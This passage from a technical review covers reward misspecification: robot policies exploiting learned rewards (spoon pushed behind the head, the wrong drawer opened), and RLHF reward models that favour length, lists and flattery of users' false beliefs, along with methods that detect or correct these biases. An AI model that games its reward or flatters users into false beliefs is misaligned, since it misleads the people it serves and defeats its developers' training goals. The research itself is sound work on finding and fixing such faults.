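The same remedy did not help in Feeding, because the reward depends on the misleading input. Let d be the spoon's position relative to the mouth in metres, negative in front of the face and positive behind it. This part of the reward should be −|d|, which rises as the spoon gets closer to the mouth. In nearly all the recordings, the spoon approached from the front, where −|d| and d are equal, and the model learned something close to d. At 20 cm behind the mouth, the true value is −0.2 but the learned value is +0.2, so the robot moved the spoon past the mouth and behind the head. The cause is the same lack of variety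 in the data, but the spoon's position is not an artifact in the sense used here, because the right action depends on it.

Itch scratching was harder still. Adding data, enlarging the network and removing irrelevant inputs did not produce a working reward. Performance rose sharply only when the researchers added an input indicating whether the robot had made a proper scratching movement.

Test accuracy did little to reveal these failures. When Tien and colleagues added errors to the preferences, some models with a validation accuracy of 99.5% produced worse behaviour than others with 98.5%. They also compared learned and true rewards with EPIC, a distance measure that ignores differences such as potential shaping. The reward learned by a larger network was closer to the true reward than a smaller network's on the recorded behaviour (0.21 against 0.23), but farther on the states its policy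 visited (0.71 against 0.60).

Tien and colleagues tried penalizing the policy for leaving the range of the recordings, using a second network to estimate how far it had strayed. Results got worse, apparently because the policy learned to exploit that network too. Collecting new comparisons from the policy's own behaviour over 50 rounds did not fix the problem either. In HalfCheetah, however, where the reward depends almost entirely on forward speed, the model trained on the most comparisons correctly gave the better policy the higher score.

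### Asking better questions

When ordinary comparisons leave several explanations open, researchers can choose comparisons that rule some out. Chen and colleagues, who described the failure with two correlated features, built small grid tasks called Confusing Minigrid to study this. In three of the tasks, the agent carries a glass of water to a goal. The water ripples when the agent moves and settles when it stops. In recordings of agents that walk to the goal and stop there, still water predicts success, so a reward model may learn to reward still water. A policy trained on that reward can earn it by standing still anywhere.

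Their remedy, IMPEC (information-guided preference chain), works as follows:

1. Train a reward model that keeps a range of plausible weights instead of a single value for each.
2. Find the recording whose rank would do most to narrow that range.
3. Ask a person to compare it with recordings in a list that is already in order, until its place is clear.
4. Infer its relation to every other recording in the list, add these comparisons to the training data, and repeat.

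The inference in the last step means fewer questions are needed. Finding a recording's place in a list of 30 takes about five questions if each one halves the remaining possibilities, and its place then determines the results of all 30 comparisons.

With the same number of questions, IMPEC achieved a higher average return than ordinary preference learning in all six tasks. In the task where the agent must also avoid lava, the average rose from 8.70 to 17.65. Most of the gain came from fewer complete failures. The evidence is modest because, with five runs per task, only one of the six differences had a p-value below 0.05. In a larger comparison, 2 of 25 runs failed with IMPEC and 6 of 25 without it (p = 0.08). IMPEC also chooses only among existing recordings, so it can't help if the water is still in every successful recording and never in an unsuccessful one.

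Another option is to ask people for their reasons. In *Causally Robust Reward Learning from Reason-Augmented Preference Feedback*, Hwang, Korkmaz and colleagues (2026) had a simulated robot handle the larger of two cubes. In the picking task, the larger cube was always red during training. A reward model trained on images ranked 83.3% of familiar pairs correctly, but only 16.7% after the researchers swapped the colours. The two figures add up to 100%, as expected if the model followed colour and ignored size.

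Their method, ReCouPLe, turns a stated reason, such as "the cube is larger", into a list of numbers ψ. It then splits the model's description of a recording, φ, into a part that points in the direction of ψ and a remainder:

φ∥ = (φ·ψ / ‖ψ‖²) ψ

φ⊥ = φ − φ∥

Training requires the first part to explain the preference and, in the stricter version, penalizes any difference in reward that comes from the second part. The first part could still encode colour, so the method also needs other tasks where the reason for the preference is the same but the larger cube is blue. Colour then can't explain the preferences in all of the tasks.

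With one such task added, accuracy on the swapped picking pairs was 70.7% with reasons and still 16.7% without them. With four tasks in all, it was 96.0% with reasons and 53.3% without, so the extra tasks accounted for part of the improvement. A program generated the reasons, and real people may give vaguer ones.

A person can also correct what a robot learns by changing the scene. *Environment Edits as a Corrective Signal for Reward Learning* (2026) describes a robot that had to learn a feature related to a laptop while a cup was nearby. Corrections to the robot's movements did not show which of the two objects mattered to the person, and every model tested gave high values around both. When the person moved the laptop away, one of the models learned something close to the right feature.

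### Video reward models that follow the clock

Newer reward models for robots are built on vision-language models. Given a video and an instruction, they estimate how much of the task the robot has completed. Without further training, even strong general models are easy to exploit. *SOLE-R1* (2026) reports that when GPT-5 and Gemini supplied the reward, failures came mainly from policies that raised the estimated progress without solving the task. *From Demonstrations to Rewards* (2026) describes a policy that earned increasing predicted reward on a nut-assembly task but never completed it.

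Specialized training introduces a cue of its own. Liang, Korkmaz and colleagues (2026), in *Robometer*, trained a reward model on over a million robot and human recordings. For frame t of a successful recording with T frames, the progress label was

p_t = t / T

The label is the fraction of the recording that has elapsed. A network that could infer the time from its input would predict the label perfectly without learning anything about the task, much like a Sonic agent that follows the timer.

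A common test can't detect this fault because it checks only whether later frames of a successful recording get higher scores. *Robotic Reward Models in the Foundation-Model Era* (Liang, Lin and colleagues, 2026) points out that any score that rises with time will pass. Playing the recording backwards reveals more, because the task comes undone while time still moves forward. *RoboValue* (Liu, Du and colleagues, 2026) includes a case in which the estimated progress rises during reverse playback. It also reports that models that scored well on forward progress could respond poorly when a robot undid its own work.

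The Robometer team cut every clip to eight frames so that length could not indicate quality, and added clips with a reversed segment, in which the progress labels fall. *RynnValue* (2026) describes a model trained on shuffled frames. In one real recording, its estimate dropped sharply when the robot moved away from the goal, while Robometer's barely changed. The survey by Liang, Lin and colleagues still found the problem across the field. In its tests of 27 reward models on 1,117 videos of real robots, the moment-to-moment scores followed the course of the attempt more closely than the state of the task. But the best models' final scores were good enough for choosing between whole attempts.

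### Opening the wrong drawer

A more accurate reward model helps, up to a point. In *RoboReward*, Lee, Wagenmaker and colleagues (2026) trained policies on reward models of varying quality in three simulated tasks, and found a correlation of 0.83 between a model's accuracy on held-out recordings and the policy's performance. This is compatible with the results of Tien and colleagues, because Lee and colleagues compared an untrained model with versions at different stages of training, where accuracy separates poor models from decent ones. Tien and colleagues' models for Reacher and Feeding were all accurate, and the policy's performance depended on which few cases they got wrong.

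When the Robometer team trained a real robot arm with the reward model that Lee and colleagues released, the model often gave the maximum reward for picking up the wrong object. The arm's success rate rose from 20% to 55%, compared with 85% when Robometer supplied the reward.

Robometer had a similar weakness. In *CriticHack*, Luo, Xu and colleagues (2026) trained a simulated arm to open the middle drawer of a cabinet whose upper drawer was already partly open. Before this training, the arm succeeded in 17.2% of attempts and wrongly opened the upper drawer further in 14.1%. The table gives the changes in percentage points.

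| Reward used in training | Middle drawer opened | Wrong drawer opened |
|---|---|---|
| Robometer | +10.2 | +10.9 |
| RoboReward-8B | +5.9 | +11.6 |
| True completion signal | +13.9 | +1.6 |

A developer who tracked only the success rate would have seen steady improvement. The reward model, Robometer, scored a random success above a random failure 85% of the time, but most failures were attempts in which little happened. When the robot had opened the wrong drawer, the figure was 54%, barely better than guessing. Like the robot policies that ignored their instructions, Robometer recognized that the task was to open a drawer but not which drawer.

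Luo and colleagues explain the result with a standard formula. Suppose training maximizes reward but penalizes departures from the initial policy π₀, with a weight β on the penalty. The best policy then produces each possible attempt τ with probability

π(τ) ∝ π₀(τ) · exp(r(τ)/β)

When β is large, a type of outcome becomes more common if its average reward is above the average for all attempts, even if it scores lower than success. Robometer gave an average of 0.64 to successes, 0.61 to wrong-drawer attempts and 0.32 to all attempts together, which implies about 0.18 for the remaining failures. If we assume that every attempt gets the average score for its type and take β = 0.5, successes rise from 17% to 30% of attempts and wrong-drawer attempts from 14% to 23%, while attempts in which the arm achieved nothing become less common.

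This suggests a check that needs no training, which is to run the initial policy, label the outcomes, and see whether wrong-object attempts score higher than the attempts they could replace. The check gave the right answer in all nine of the team's studies, and in seven of them the team made the prediction before training. In one task, the arm had to stack a red cube but sometimes stacked a decoy. The share of wrong stacks rose from 20% to 69% in the one arrangement that the check flagged, and fell to zero in the other two.

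To repair the reward, Luo and colleagues removed the misleading cue from the reward model's input. After each simulated attempt, they returned every object not named in the instruction to its starting position, re-rendered the video and scored it with Robometer. An arm that had opened the wrong drawer now appeared to have moved nothing. Training on these scores raised success by 14.1 points and wrong-drawer attempts by only 1.9. When they re-rendered the video without resetting the objects, wrong-object attempts still increased.

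The policies behaved similarly on a real arm. The initial policy opened the wrong drawer in 8.3% of trials, compared with 24.2% after simulated training with Robometer and 10.8% after simulated training with the repaired reward. The repair requires a simulator that can reset individual objects, but the check does not, because a person can label the outcomes by watching videos of the initial policy. The team's studies used between 120 and 512 of these videos.

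## Language reward models that favour length and flattery

Developers also use reward models to train chatbots through reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). The reward model is usually a language model with an extra layer that outputs one number. Developers train it with the Bradley-Terry formula on people's choices between two answers to the same question. Its scores often depend on an answer's length, formatting and agreement with the user.

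### How these cues come to predict preference

*A Long Way to Go* (Singhal, Xu and colleagues, 2023) examines three collections of answer comparisons. The longer answer was preferred in 55.7% of comparisons for general questions judged by people, 59.6% for technical questions ranked by upvotes, and 63.1% for conversations in which a program had generated the better and worse answers. Training reward models on these comparisons magnified the weak tendency to prefer length. Among answers to the same general question, the correlation between length and predicted reward was 0.72. The reward models learned little from most comparisons, and their confident predictions, right or wrong, mostly favoured the longer answer.

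Training a chatbot on the general questions lengthened its average answer from 100 to 230 tokens (words or parts of words). To see how much of the gain in reward came from length, Singhal and colleagues sorted the answers into bands 20 tokens wide and compared rewards before and after training within each band. Within these bands, only 2% of the gain remained for the general questions, 27% for conversations and 53% for technical questions.

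They then replaced the reward model with a formula that looks only at length:

R(y) = 1 − |length(y)/L − 1|

Here L is a target length, and the reward falls as the length of the answer y moves away from L. The table shows how often language-model judges preferred the trained chatbot's answers to those of the original model.

| Questions | Trained on learned reward | Trained on length alone |
|---|---|---|
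| General | 58% | 56% |
| Technical | 58% | 59% |
| Conversations | 63% | 64% |

Even if the judges also favoured long answers, that can't fully explain the result. On the general questions, the longest of eight answers from the original model averaged 141 tokens, compared with 118 for the length-trained chatbot's answers, but won only 48% of comparisons. Training on length must have changed something besides length. Singhal and colleagues suggest that the usual penalty for departing from the original model ruled out repetitive padding, so the chatbot had to become more descriptive.

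Training data can also favour formatting. *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog* (Bharadwaj, Malaviya and colleagues, 2025) examined 2,500 comparisons from a dataset used to train many open reward models. When only one of the two answers contained a list, it was preferred 65.5% of the time. For technical jargon, the figure was 54.4%.

Agreement with the user is the third cue. *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models* (2023) found that matching the user's beliefs was consistently one of the best predictors of which answers people chose in a dataset from Anthropic. Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, offer two explanations. A rater may find a supportive answer kinder without sharing the user's belief, or may hold the same mistaken belief. They conjecture that if the second explanation matters, the bias should be strongest when the person who wrote the question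 also judges the answers.

*From Preference Data to Personalization* (2026) checked three datasets and found that preferred answers were only somewhat more validating on average, with many ties. The largest differences often occurred where agreement was appropriate.

Shapira and colleagues also work out when such a tendency ends up in the reward. For a question that contains a false belief, let P be the probability that people prefer a given agreeing answer to a given correcting one. Average the log-odds over all such pairs:

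B = E[log(P / (1 − P))]

If the Bradley-Terry formula can fit people's preferences exactly, the learned reward is higher on average for agreement if and only if B is positive. Agreeing answers can win most comparisons even when B is negative. Suppose one agreeing answer competes with ten corrections. It has a 60% chance of beating each of the first nine, but only a 1% chance of beating the tenth, an outstanding explanation. It wins 54% of comparisons on average, yet B, the average log-odds of it winning, is (9 × 0.405 − 4.595)/10 ≈ −0.09, so the corrections receive a higher reward on average.

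To test real reward models, researchers generated 64 answers that agreed with the false belief in each question and 64 that corrected it. The agreeing answers had the higher average score on roughly 30% to 40% of the questions. The researchers then had a chatbot write several answers to each question and kept the one with the highest reward. As the number of candidates grew, the chosen answer agreed with the false belief more often on the questions where agreement had scored higher, and less often on the rest.

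### Why length is harder to call an artifact

A tester can change a game's score display alone, but can't lengthen an answer without changing its content. The extra words may add useful information, which can improve the answer, or padding, which usually makes it worse. For this reason, Singhal and colleagues accept that length may be a legitimate thing to reward.

In principle, length should matter little once a judge knows an answer's full content and how clear it is. But a reward model has to infer both from the text, and length is much easier to detect.

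Singhal and colleagues tried to remove the correlation between length and reward by discarding comparisons until longer and shorter answers won equally often. On the general questions, the correlation fell from 0.72 to −0.13, but the reward model's accuracy fell from 61.5% to 52.6%, close to guessing. Having less data may explain some of that loss, but the loss suggests that the model had learned little besides length. The method worked better on the technical questions, where a chatbot trained on the balanced reward wrote answers of 148 tokens instead of 257, and the judges preferred them 57% of the time. In the conversations, the correlation hardly changed (0.67 and 0.62), so it was not caused only by longer answers winning more often.

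Covering the cue, which helped with the score display in Sonic, is possible for bullet points and opening compliments but not for length or agreement. A program can turn a list into prose with the same content, or delete a compliment. But it can't remove an answer's agreement with the user's claim without changing the answer, and agreement is right when the claim is true.

### Rewriting an answer twice

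When researchers can't hide an attribute, they can change it and see how the reward responds. This is counterfactual rewriting, and its simplest form has four steps:

1. Take an answer and label whether it has the attribute, such as a positive tone.
2. Ask a language model to reverse that attribute and change nothing else.
3. Score both versions with the reward model and subtract one score from the other.
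4. Repeat this for many answers and average the differences.

The second step never works perfectly. *RATE* (Reber, Richardson and colleagues, 2024) found that GPT-4o nearly always corrected typos while making the requested change. To show how this distorts the measured effect, the researchers added typos to film reviews that began with a vowel, then measured the effect of starting with a vowel on the reward, which should be about zero. One such review scored −7.6, and its rewrite, which began with a consonant, scored −5.6. The vowel therefore appeared to lower the reward by two points, although the likely cause was the typos.

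Their solution is to rewrite the rewrite back again and compare the two rewritten versions. The second rewrite of this review began with a vowel but had no typos, and it also scored −5.6, which gives the vowel an effect of zero. Let Re(y, w) be answer y rewritten so that the attribute is present (w = 1) or absent (w = 0), and let R be the reward. For an answer that had the attribute at the start, the estimated effect is

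δ = R(Re(Re(y, 0), 1)) − R(Re(y, 0))

and for one that lacked it,

δ = R(Re(y, 1)) − R(Re(Re(y, 1), 0))

As Reber and colleagues added more typos, the single-rewrite estimate moved further from zero, while the double-rewrite estimate stayed close to it.

RATE is provably correct on average under two assumptions. The accidental changes must not depend on the direction of the rewrite, and their effect on the reward must add to the effect of the attribute. The first assumption is plausible for typos but doubtful for length. A request for a longer answer tends to add examples and a request for a shorter one tends to remove them, so these changes don't cancel. For length, RATE therefore measures the combined effect of the extra words and the information they add, and the share of each depends partly on how the request is worded.

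Even so, RATE's estimates of the length effect in leading reward models were much smaller than those from comparing long answers with short ones. Reber and colleagues conclude that reported length bias may come mainly from naive evaluation. By the same reasoning, the correlation of 0.72 in the 2023 experiments may overstate the effect of length itself. Reber and colleagues also tested a reward model designed to correct several biases of an earlier one, including length. The improvement on length was smaller than it first appeared, and the newer model may have started to penalize complexity.

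### Comparing the reward model with people

A reward model's preference for an attribute is a fault only if people don't share it. Bharadwaj and colleagues used double rewriting to make 100 pairs of answers for each of five attributes: length, list structure, jargon, flattery and vagueness. Three people judged each pair. Skew is the share of pairs in which the model favours the version with more of the attribute, and miscalibration is the share in which its choice differs from the majority's.

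The four reward models favoured the version with lists in 89.5% of pairs, but people mostly favoured it too, and miscalibration was only 12.6%. Without the human judgements, lists would have looked like the worst problem. The models chose the longer version less often, in 60.1% of pairs, but disagreed with people more about length than about lists. For jargon and vagueness, they disagreed with people more than half the time. Average miscalibration over all five attributes was 39.4%.

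On flattery, the reward models favoured the flattering version slightly less often than people did, but they disagreed with the majority on 40.6% of pairs. A coin toss would disagree on about 50%. The 40.6% is also uncertain, because people were split about evenly, which makes a majority of three partly luck. Language models used as judges were much more clearly biased, favouring the flattering version in about 75% to 85% of pairs. Many studies, including several described here, use such judges to decide whether training helped.

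Newer reward models still have these problems. In *One Bias After Another*, Fein, Lamparth and colleagues (2026) tested five high-quality reward models, including the state of the art, and found biases involving length, flattery and overconfidence. Scores also depended on the order of the answers and on whether their style resembled that of particular language models.

### Training pairs that separate the cue from quality

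Varying the cue independently of the task greatly weakened the shortcut in CoinRun and on the robot arm. The equivalent for text is to add comparisons in which the cue no longer predicts the better answer. Bharadwaj and colleagues took comparisons in which neither answer had a given attribute and asked GPT-4o to add that attribute to the rejected answer. Further training on these pairs reduced average miscalibration from 39.4% to 32.5%.

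Nearly all of the improvement came from vagueness (22.8 points) and jargon (17.1). Length improved by only 3.4 points, while structure and flattery got worse, by 4.7 and 3.8 points. Bharadwaj and colleagues attribute the declines to overcorrection, since the models had not favoured structure or flattery more than people did. The design makes overcorrection likely, because the response with the added attribute is always the rejected one. A reward model can learn from such pairs to penalise lists instead of ignoring them.

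This method also requires a list of suspected cues. Srivastava, Singh and colleagues (2025), in *Robust Reward Modeling via Causal Rubrics*, avoid this with a method called Crome, which starts from what should count:

1. A language model lists the attributes that determine the quality of an answer to the question, such as factual accuracy and relevance.
2. It rewrites an answer to make one of these attributes better or worse. The better version becomes the winner of a new comparison.
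3. A program attaches pairs of answers to an unrelated question and labels each pair a tie.
4. Training uses the original comparisons together with those new ones that an ordinary reward model gets wrong or is unsure about.

If Δ is the difference between two predicted rewards and σ(x) = 1/(1 + e⁻ˣ), the quantity to minimize is

L = −Σ log σ(Δ_winner−loser) − (λ/2) Σ [log σ(Δ_tie) + log σ(−Δ_tie)]

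The first sum gets smaller as winners score further above losers. The second part is smallest when tied answers score the same. With λ = 1, a tie contributes 0.69 if the scores are equal and 1.13 if they differ by 2.

A long, well-formatted answer about exercise and a short, plain one are equally useless to someone who asked about tax. Labelling them a tie for that question trains the reward model not to favour length or format. This step doesn't involve rewriting the answers, so it introduces no rewriting errors. However, the reward model could learn to ignore length when both answers are irrelevant but still favour it when they are relevant.

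One version of Crome scored 87.8% on RewardBench, a set of comparisons in which the better answer is known. Ordinary training scored 81.2%, and RRM, an earlier augmentation method, 82.5%. Most of the gain over ordinary training was in safety (from 77.5% to 87.1%) and reasoning (from 85.9% to 94.4%). On a second benchmark, which alters the text without changing its meaning, Crome did better on 21 of 23 kinds of alteration. These results show greater general robustness, but they don't measure length bias separately.

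The researchers also had each reward model choose the best of several answers. With four candidates, a GPT-4 judge preferred Crome's choice in 28.1% of cases and the ordinary model's in 13.9%, and the rest were ties. With 32 candidates, the figures were 44.8% and 21.9%. Crome's advantage was larger with 32 candidates, although the judge may also be biased.

### Separating the representation

Another approach changes the reward model's internal structure. *Factored Causal Representation Learning for Robust Reward Modeling in RLHF* (Yang, Yang and colleagues, 2026) introduces CausalRM. An ordinary reward model computes the reward from h, a list of numbers that represents the question and answer. CausalRM first splits h into two lists, z_c for the features that should determine the reward and z_n for everything else, and computes the reward from z_c alone.

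An adversary tries to predict people's choices from z_n. Gradient reversal, which Gerigk and colleagues used on robot policies, trains the rest of the network to make this difficult. The full objective is

min over the network, max over the adversary, of
L_pref + λ₁·L_KL(z_c) + λ₂·L_rec + λ₃·L_KL(z_n) − λ₄·L_adv

L_pref is the error in predicting people's choices from z_c, and L_adv is the adversary's error in predicting them from z_n. The two L_KL terms limit how much information each list holds. L_rec is the error in reconstructing h from both lists together, and including this term prevents the network from simply discarding information.

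Yang and colleagues tested the effect of length by grouping preferred solutions to maths problems by length and averaging the predicted reward in each group. Under CausalRM, these averages had a standard deviation of only 0.03. The other reward models' averages varied much more and tended to be lower for longer solutions. This bias is the opposite of the usual one in chat, so a standard length penalty would have made it worse. Giving every length the same average reward is a sensible target in maths, where correctness matters most, but it would be harder to justify for open-ended questions, where longer answers may be more informative.

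A second test used a planted artifact, much like the hint boxes of Greydanus and colleagues. The phrase "Sure, here is the response:" opened 80% of the preferred answers and 20% of the rejected ones in training, but appeared equally often in both in testing. Compared with clean training, accuracy fell by 11.4 points for the standard reward model and by only 1.7 points for CausalRM. The result is better evidence about fixed phrases than about flattery, because the phrase has nothing to do with whether an answer endorses a false belief. The paper nonetheless presents this as a test of sycophancy.

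After RLHF on maths problems, the policy trained with CausalRM answered 74.0% correctly, compared with 67.8% for the policy trained with the standard reward model and 66.9% before RLHF. Another reward model, InfoRM, was only 1.8 points less accurate than the standard one on held-out comparisons, but its policy answered 48.0% correctly. As with the robot tasks of Tien and colleagues, the reward model's accuracy on recorded comparisons gave little indication of how poorly the policy would perform.

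It is less clear why CausalRM works, because nothing in the objective indicates which predictive features are spurious. If length predicts people's choices, L_pref encourages keeping it in z_c, which determines the reward, and the adversary discourages keeping it in z_n. The limit on information in z_c may explain the good results, since it favours a compact set of predictors, but length is itself a compact predictor. Crome gets the missing guidance from a language model that lists what makes an answer good.

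### Penalties and their side effects

Developers can also subtract a penalty for the unwanted attribute. Shapira and colleagues derive the smallest penalty that stops training from making a chatbot agree more with false beliefs. For each question, an agreeing answer loses

λ = max(0, (1/β) · log(m₁/m₀))

Here β is the strength of the optimization, and m₁ and m₀ are the averages of exp(β × reward) over the original model's agreeing and correcting answers. If every agreeing answer scored 0.5 above every correcting one, the penalty would be 0.5. The paper did not test the penalty in training. Using it requires a program that reliably detects agreement, and someone has to know when the user is wrong, because the penalty must apply only then.

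Penalising one cue can make a model rely more on another. In *Reward Bias Substitution*, Lamparth, Fein and colleagues (2026) trained a small chatbot on a reward model's score minus λ points for every 100 tokens. The figures are averages over four training runs.

| Measure | No penalty | Strongest penalty (λ = 8) |
|---|---|---|
| Answer length | 204 tokens | 170 tokens |
| Confidence expressed in answers | 0.80 | 0.84 |
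| Accuracy on open-ended factual questions | 56% | 41% |

Accuracy on multiple-choice questions did not change, so a developer who checked only that and the length would have called the penalty a success. Lamparth and colleagues explain that expressing doubt takes words, and that reward models tend to score confident answers highly. The chatbot's answers therefore became shorter and more confident but less often right. The experiment doesn't show how much of the lost accuracy came from overconfidence and how much from brevity itself.

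Flattery could increase in the same way. In 14,375 answers to people who described a conflict in which they were at fault, those that took the person's side were about 125 characters shorter than the rest. A length penalty might therefore favour siding with the person, although the chatbot in the experiment did not become significantly more sycophantic.

Correcting a reward model for length after training can also give misleading results. Lamparth and colleagues re-examined a published correction that reduced the average strength of the correlation between length and reward from 0.316 to 0.037 across all questions. After the correction, however, the four leading reward models they tested favoured shorter answers among those to the same question.

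Lamparth and colleagues prove that no score computed on a fixed set of answers can always distinguish a successful correction from one that has moved the bias elsewhere or gone too far, even if the tester knows the true quality of every answer. The outcome also depends on which answers the chatbot tends to write, so testers need to check what a policy does after training on the reward, as with the robot arm that opened the wrong drawer. Lamparth and colleagues recommend doing this with at least two starting models and measuring length, confidence and sycophancy along with correctness. None of the 30 published corrections they reviewed came with enough evidence to show that it had removed a bias without creating another.

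## Attribution, cue removal and causal imitation compared

The table compares what attribution, cue removal and causal imitation learning each require and what their results establish, using earlier cases as examples.

| Question | Attribution | Removing or randomizing a cue | Causal imitation learning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Must the tester know the cue beforehand? | Not to draw a map, but usually to recognize the fault. Sorting many maps did reveal the padding on aeroplane photographs. | Yes. The coin shortcut in CoinRun showed only when someone moved the coin. | It varies. A mask search needs only a list of variables, but the adversary for driving policies needs to know that the previous action is the problem. |
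| What access does it need? | Weights for gradients and relevance, or only inputs and outputs for blurring | The running agent and a way to edit its input, such as a game's memory or a tag in a prompt | Expert recordings, plus trial runs, expert answers, random starts or a causal graph |
| What does a positive result establish? | The output is sensitive to that region, as with the planted hint boxes. | This agent depends on the cue. A crossed test also shows how, as when the robot arm reached for the wrong bag. | A policy does better without the variable, as with the brake light, or can safely ignore it if the causal graph is right. |
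| What causes misses? | A cue that a sound agent would also watch, such as the opponent's paddle in Pong | A substitute that stays in view, such as the clouds in Sonic | Trials in which the cue stays reliable, such as the compass in an unchanged wind |
| What causes false alarms? | An altered output that leaves the best policy alone, as in the reward model that penalized visible goals | An edit that changes something else too, such as a rewrite that also corrects typos | Noisy returns or a wrong causal graph |
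| What does it cost? | About 256 network runs per Atari frame for blurring, plus a person's time | Often hundreds of episodes, or a new training run | At least one new policy, plus the trials or expert time |

Leaving out a cue can also reduce performance if the cue is mostly right. Tagor and colleagues varied how strongly the wind disturbed the compass in their ant mazes. At 15% of full strength, GAIL succeeded in 80.5% of medium mazes with the compass and 76.6% without it. At full strength, the figures were 0% and 74.1%. In the large maze, even the weak disturbance was harmful because small errors in heading had more time to add up. The best policy with the compass reached 21.2%, compared with 51.8% for the best one without it.

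### When nobody knows the cue

Researchers who used attribution successfully often already suspected a particular cue. Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2022), in *Post hoc Explanations may be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation*, tested attribution without such a suspicion. They added a hospital tag, a striped pattern or a blurred background to hand X-rays, knee X-rays and dog photographs. They paired each cue with a single class, such as the hands of children before puberty.

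They then added the cue to images that the network had placed in another class. They counted the network as faulty if it moved more than 85% of these images to the cue's class, and as normal if it moved fewer than 10%. They compared heat maps using structural similarity, which is 1 for identical images and close to 0 for unrelated ones. The table gives the results for hand X-rays with the tag. Guided backpropagation is a gradient method that ignores negative contributions.

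| Comparison | Three other gradient methods | Guided backpropagation |
|---|---|---|
| Faulty network's map of a tagged image, and a map of the tag alone | 0.65 to 0.67 | 0.81 |
| Faulty and normal networks' maps of untagged images | 0.35 to 0.39 | 0.75 |
| Normal network's map of a tagged image, and a map of the tag alone | 0.46 to 0.56 | 0.61 |

The top row shows that the maps could confirm reliance on a visible tag. But the bottom row shows that maps of normal networks also resembled the tag, so a bright tag could be a false alarm. Guided backpropagation was the best at confirming a known tag but also the most prone to false alarms. All the methods did poorly on the blurred background, even when the tester knew about it.

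The middle row represents an auditor who has no tagged images. Adebayo and colleagues conclude that the maps would not reveal the fault, although most of the methods did produce different maps for the two networks, since a similarity of 0.2 to 0.4 is weak by their rule of thumb. But an auditor usually has no normal network for comparison, and a map of an untagged image can't show a tag.

They also asked 200 people, about half of whom had trained a machine learning model, whether they would recommend a dog-breed classifier for use, on a scale from 1 (definitely not) to 5 (definitely). The median rating for the faulty classifier was 4 without explanations and 3, the midpoint, with heat maps, whether or not people had been warned about possible false cues. The rating fell to 2 only when people had the warning and also saw scores for named concepts, including the false cue. These scores can only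 reveal cues that someone has already named.

Cardozo, Islas Montero and colleagues (2022), in *Explainer Divergence Scores (EDS)*, replied that heat maps contain more information than people can see. They trained 100 networks with a planted cue and 100 without, then trained a classifier to tell from a heat map which kind of network had produced it. The classifier was right on unseen networks 80% of the time when the cue was a square, 83% when it was a stripe and 72% when it was noise over the whole image, compared with 50% for guessing. It often succeeded even on images without the cue, provided they belonged to the class the cue had accompanied.

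Cardozo and colleagues also showed that similarity scores can mislead, since heat maps of pure noise scored above 0.96 on all three kinds of comparison. But their classifier was trained on 140 networks, half of which had the fault it was meant to detect, so it had examples of the fault even though a person looking at the maps did not know the cue.

Newer methods rely less on a viewer's impression. *Localising Shortcut Learning in Pixel Space* (2025) divides images into blocks, ranks the blocks by attribution and tests statistically whether the rankings differ between models, so it still needs at least two models. Numerical scores can also be wrong. In *Hide and Seek* (2026), networks relied less on real features as a planted shortcut became stronger, so attribution to those features should have fallen. For face photographs, one method's scores rose instead, with a correlation of −0.84 between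 attribution and accuracy on clean images.

A dark region on an attribution map doesn't prove that the agent ignores that region, either. *Rethinking Explainable Machine Learning as Applied Statistics* (2024) lists as a common error the belief that a feature with zero attribution is irrelevant. Suppose an agent jumps if it sees a pit or if the timer reads 0:12. When both are present, the agent still jumps if only one is blurred, so a method that blurs one region at a time would give both a score of zero.

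For text classifiers, *UNMASK* (2026) screens cues with a search that takes little compute, then intervenes on the selected cues by testing the model on edited texts. For each candidate cue, the search looks at training examples that contain the cue but whose correct label is not the one it usually accompanies. If the model predicts the usual label more often on these examples than on examples without the cue, the cue goes on to the test with edited texts. The search needs such exceptions in the data, and the running game has none because the timer reads 0:12 only at the pit.

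Developers can also trace a failure to training examples instead of pixels. *CUPID* (2025) describes a robot that had to pull a book off a shelf, sideways or upwards depending on whether another book lay on top. In the demonstrations, a white background was correlated with pulling sideways, and the robot often pulled sideways even when this made the upper book fall. Finding the demonstrations responsible and rebalancing the data raised success from 44% to 84%. This method identifies which data to change, but someone has to observe failures first.

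### Two traps in removing a cue

A mask can hurt an agent's performance just because the agent has never seen one. In *Missingness Bias in Model Debugging*, Jain, Salman and colleagues (2022) blacked out small patches of photographs. A standard convolutional network soon changed its predictions, often to "crossword puzzle" or "maze", even when the least relevant patches went first. A common test of attribution hides the highest-scoring patches and counts how many predictions change. With blacked-out patches, random scores did about as well on this test as real ones. *Missingness Bias Calibration in Feature Attribution Explanations* (Sridhar, Xue and Wong, 2026) gives an example in which masking irrelevant parts of a brain scan changed the prediction from "tumor" to "healthy", although the tumor was still visible.

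A tester who covers a timer therefore also needs a control mask, which is a patch of the same size and colour placed over something equally unimportant, such as empty sky. The effect of losing the timer is the difference between the two masked conditions, not the difference from the untouched screen. Several control positions are better than one, because a network may be more sensitive to some parts of the screen than others.

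Complete input can be unfamiliar to a policy trained with masks. Chen and colleagues trained a robot policy with random masks over its features, and it succeeded in only 2% of tests when every feature was visible. They suspect this was partly due to a lack of training on complete input.

Jain and colleagues reduced the problem by using a vision transformer, which processes an image as separate patches, and leaving some patches out. Training with masks also helps, but it produces a different network from the one under test. Sridhar and colleagues leave the network unchanged and adjust its output scores z to Wz + b, choosing W and b so that predictions on masked inputs match those on complete ones. An auditor should not fit this correction with masks over the suspected cue, because the correction could then hide the dependence the audit is meant to find. Replacing the timer's digits with other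 real digits avoids creating a strange patch.

The other mistake is to confuse removing a cue at test time with removing it before training. Hiding a cue from a finished agent tests whether that agent uses it, while hiding it before training tests what an agent can learn without it. Changing the score in Amidar and removing it from the input of the Seaquest reward model were both tests of a finished agent, whereas the black rectangle in Sonic was present throughout training.

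Hiding a cue from a finished agent can do more harm than training without it, or less. In Pong, finished agents failed when the opponent disappeared, but agents trained without seeing the opponent played well, so the finished agents were using a cue they didn't need. A finished policy might also ignore a timer that had helped it to learn, for instance by making the value estimate more accurate during training. Hiding the timer would then do harm only if it was hidden from the start of training. Even if a retrained agent scores well, it may have switched to another misleading cue, such as the clouds.

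### Training an agent on its own saliency map

Attribution can also become part of training. Bertoin, Zouitine and colleagues (2022), in *Look where you look! Saliency-guided Q-networks for generalization in visual Reinforcement Learning*, train an agent to depend on the pixels that its own map marks as important:

1. Measure how strongly each pixel of the screen s affects Q(s, a), the expected future reward after action a.
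2. Make a mask M that keeps the most salient pixels, 5% of them in most tasks, and blacks out the rest.
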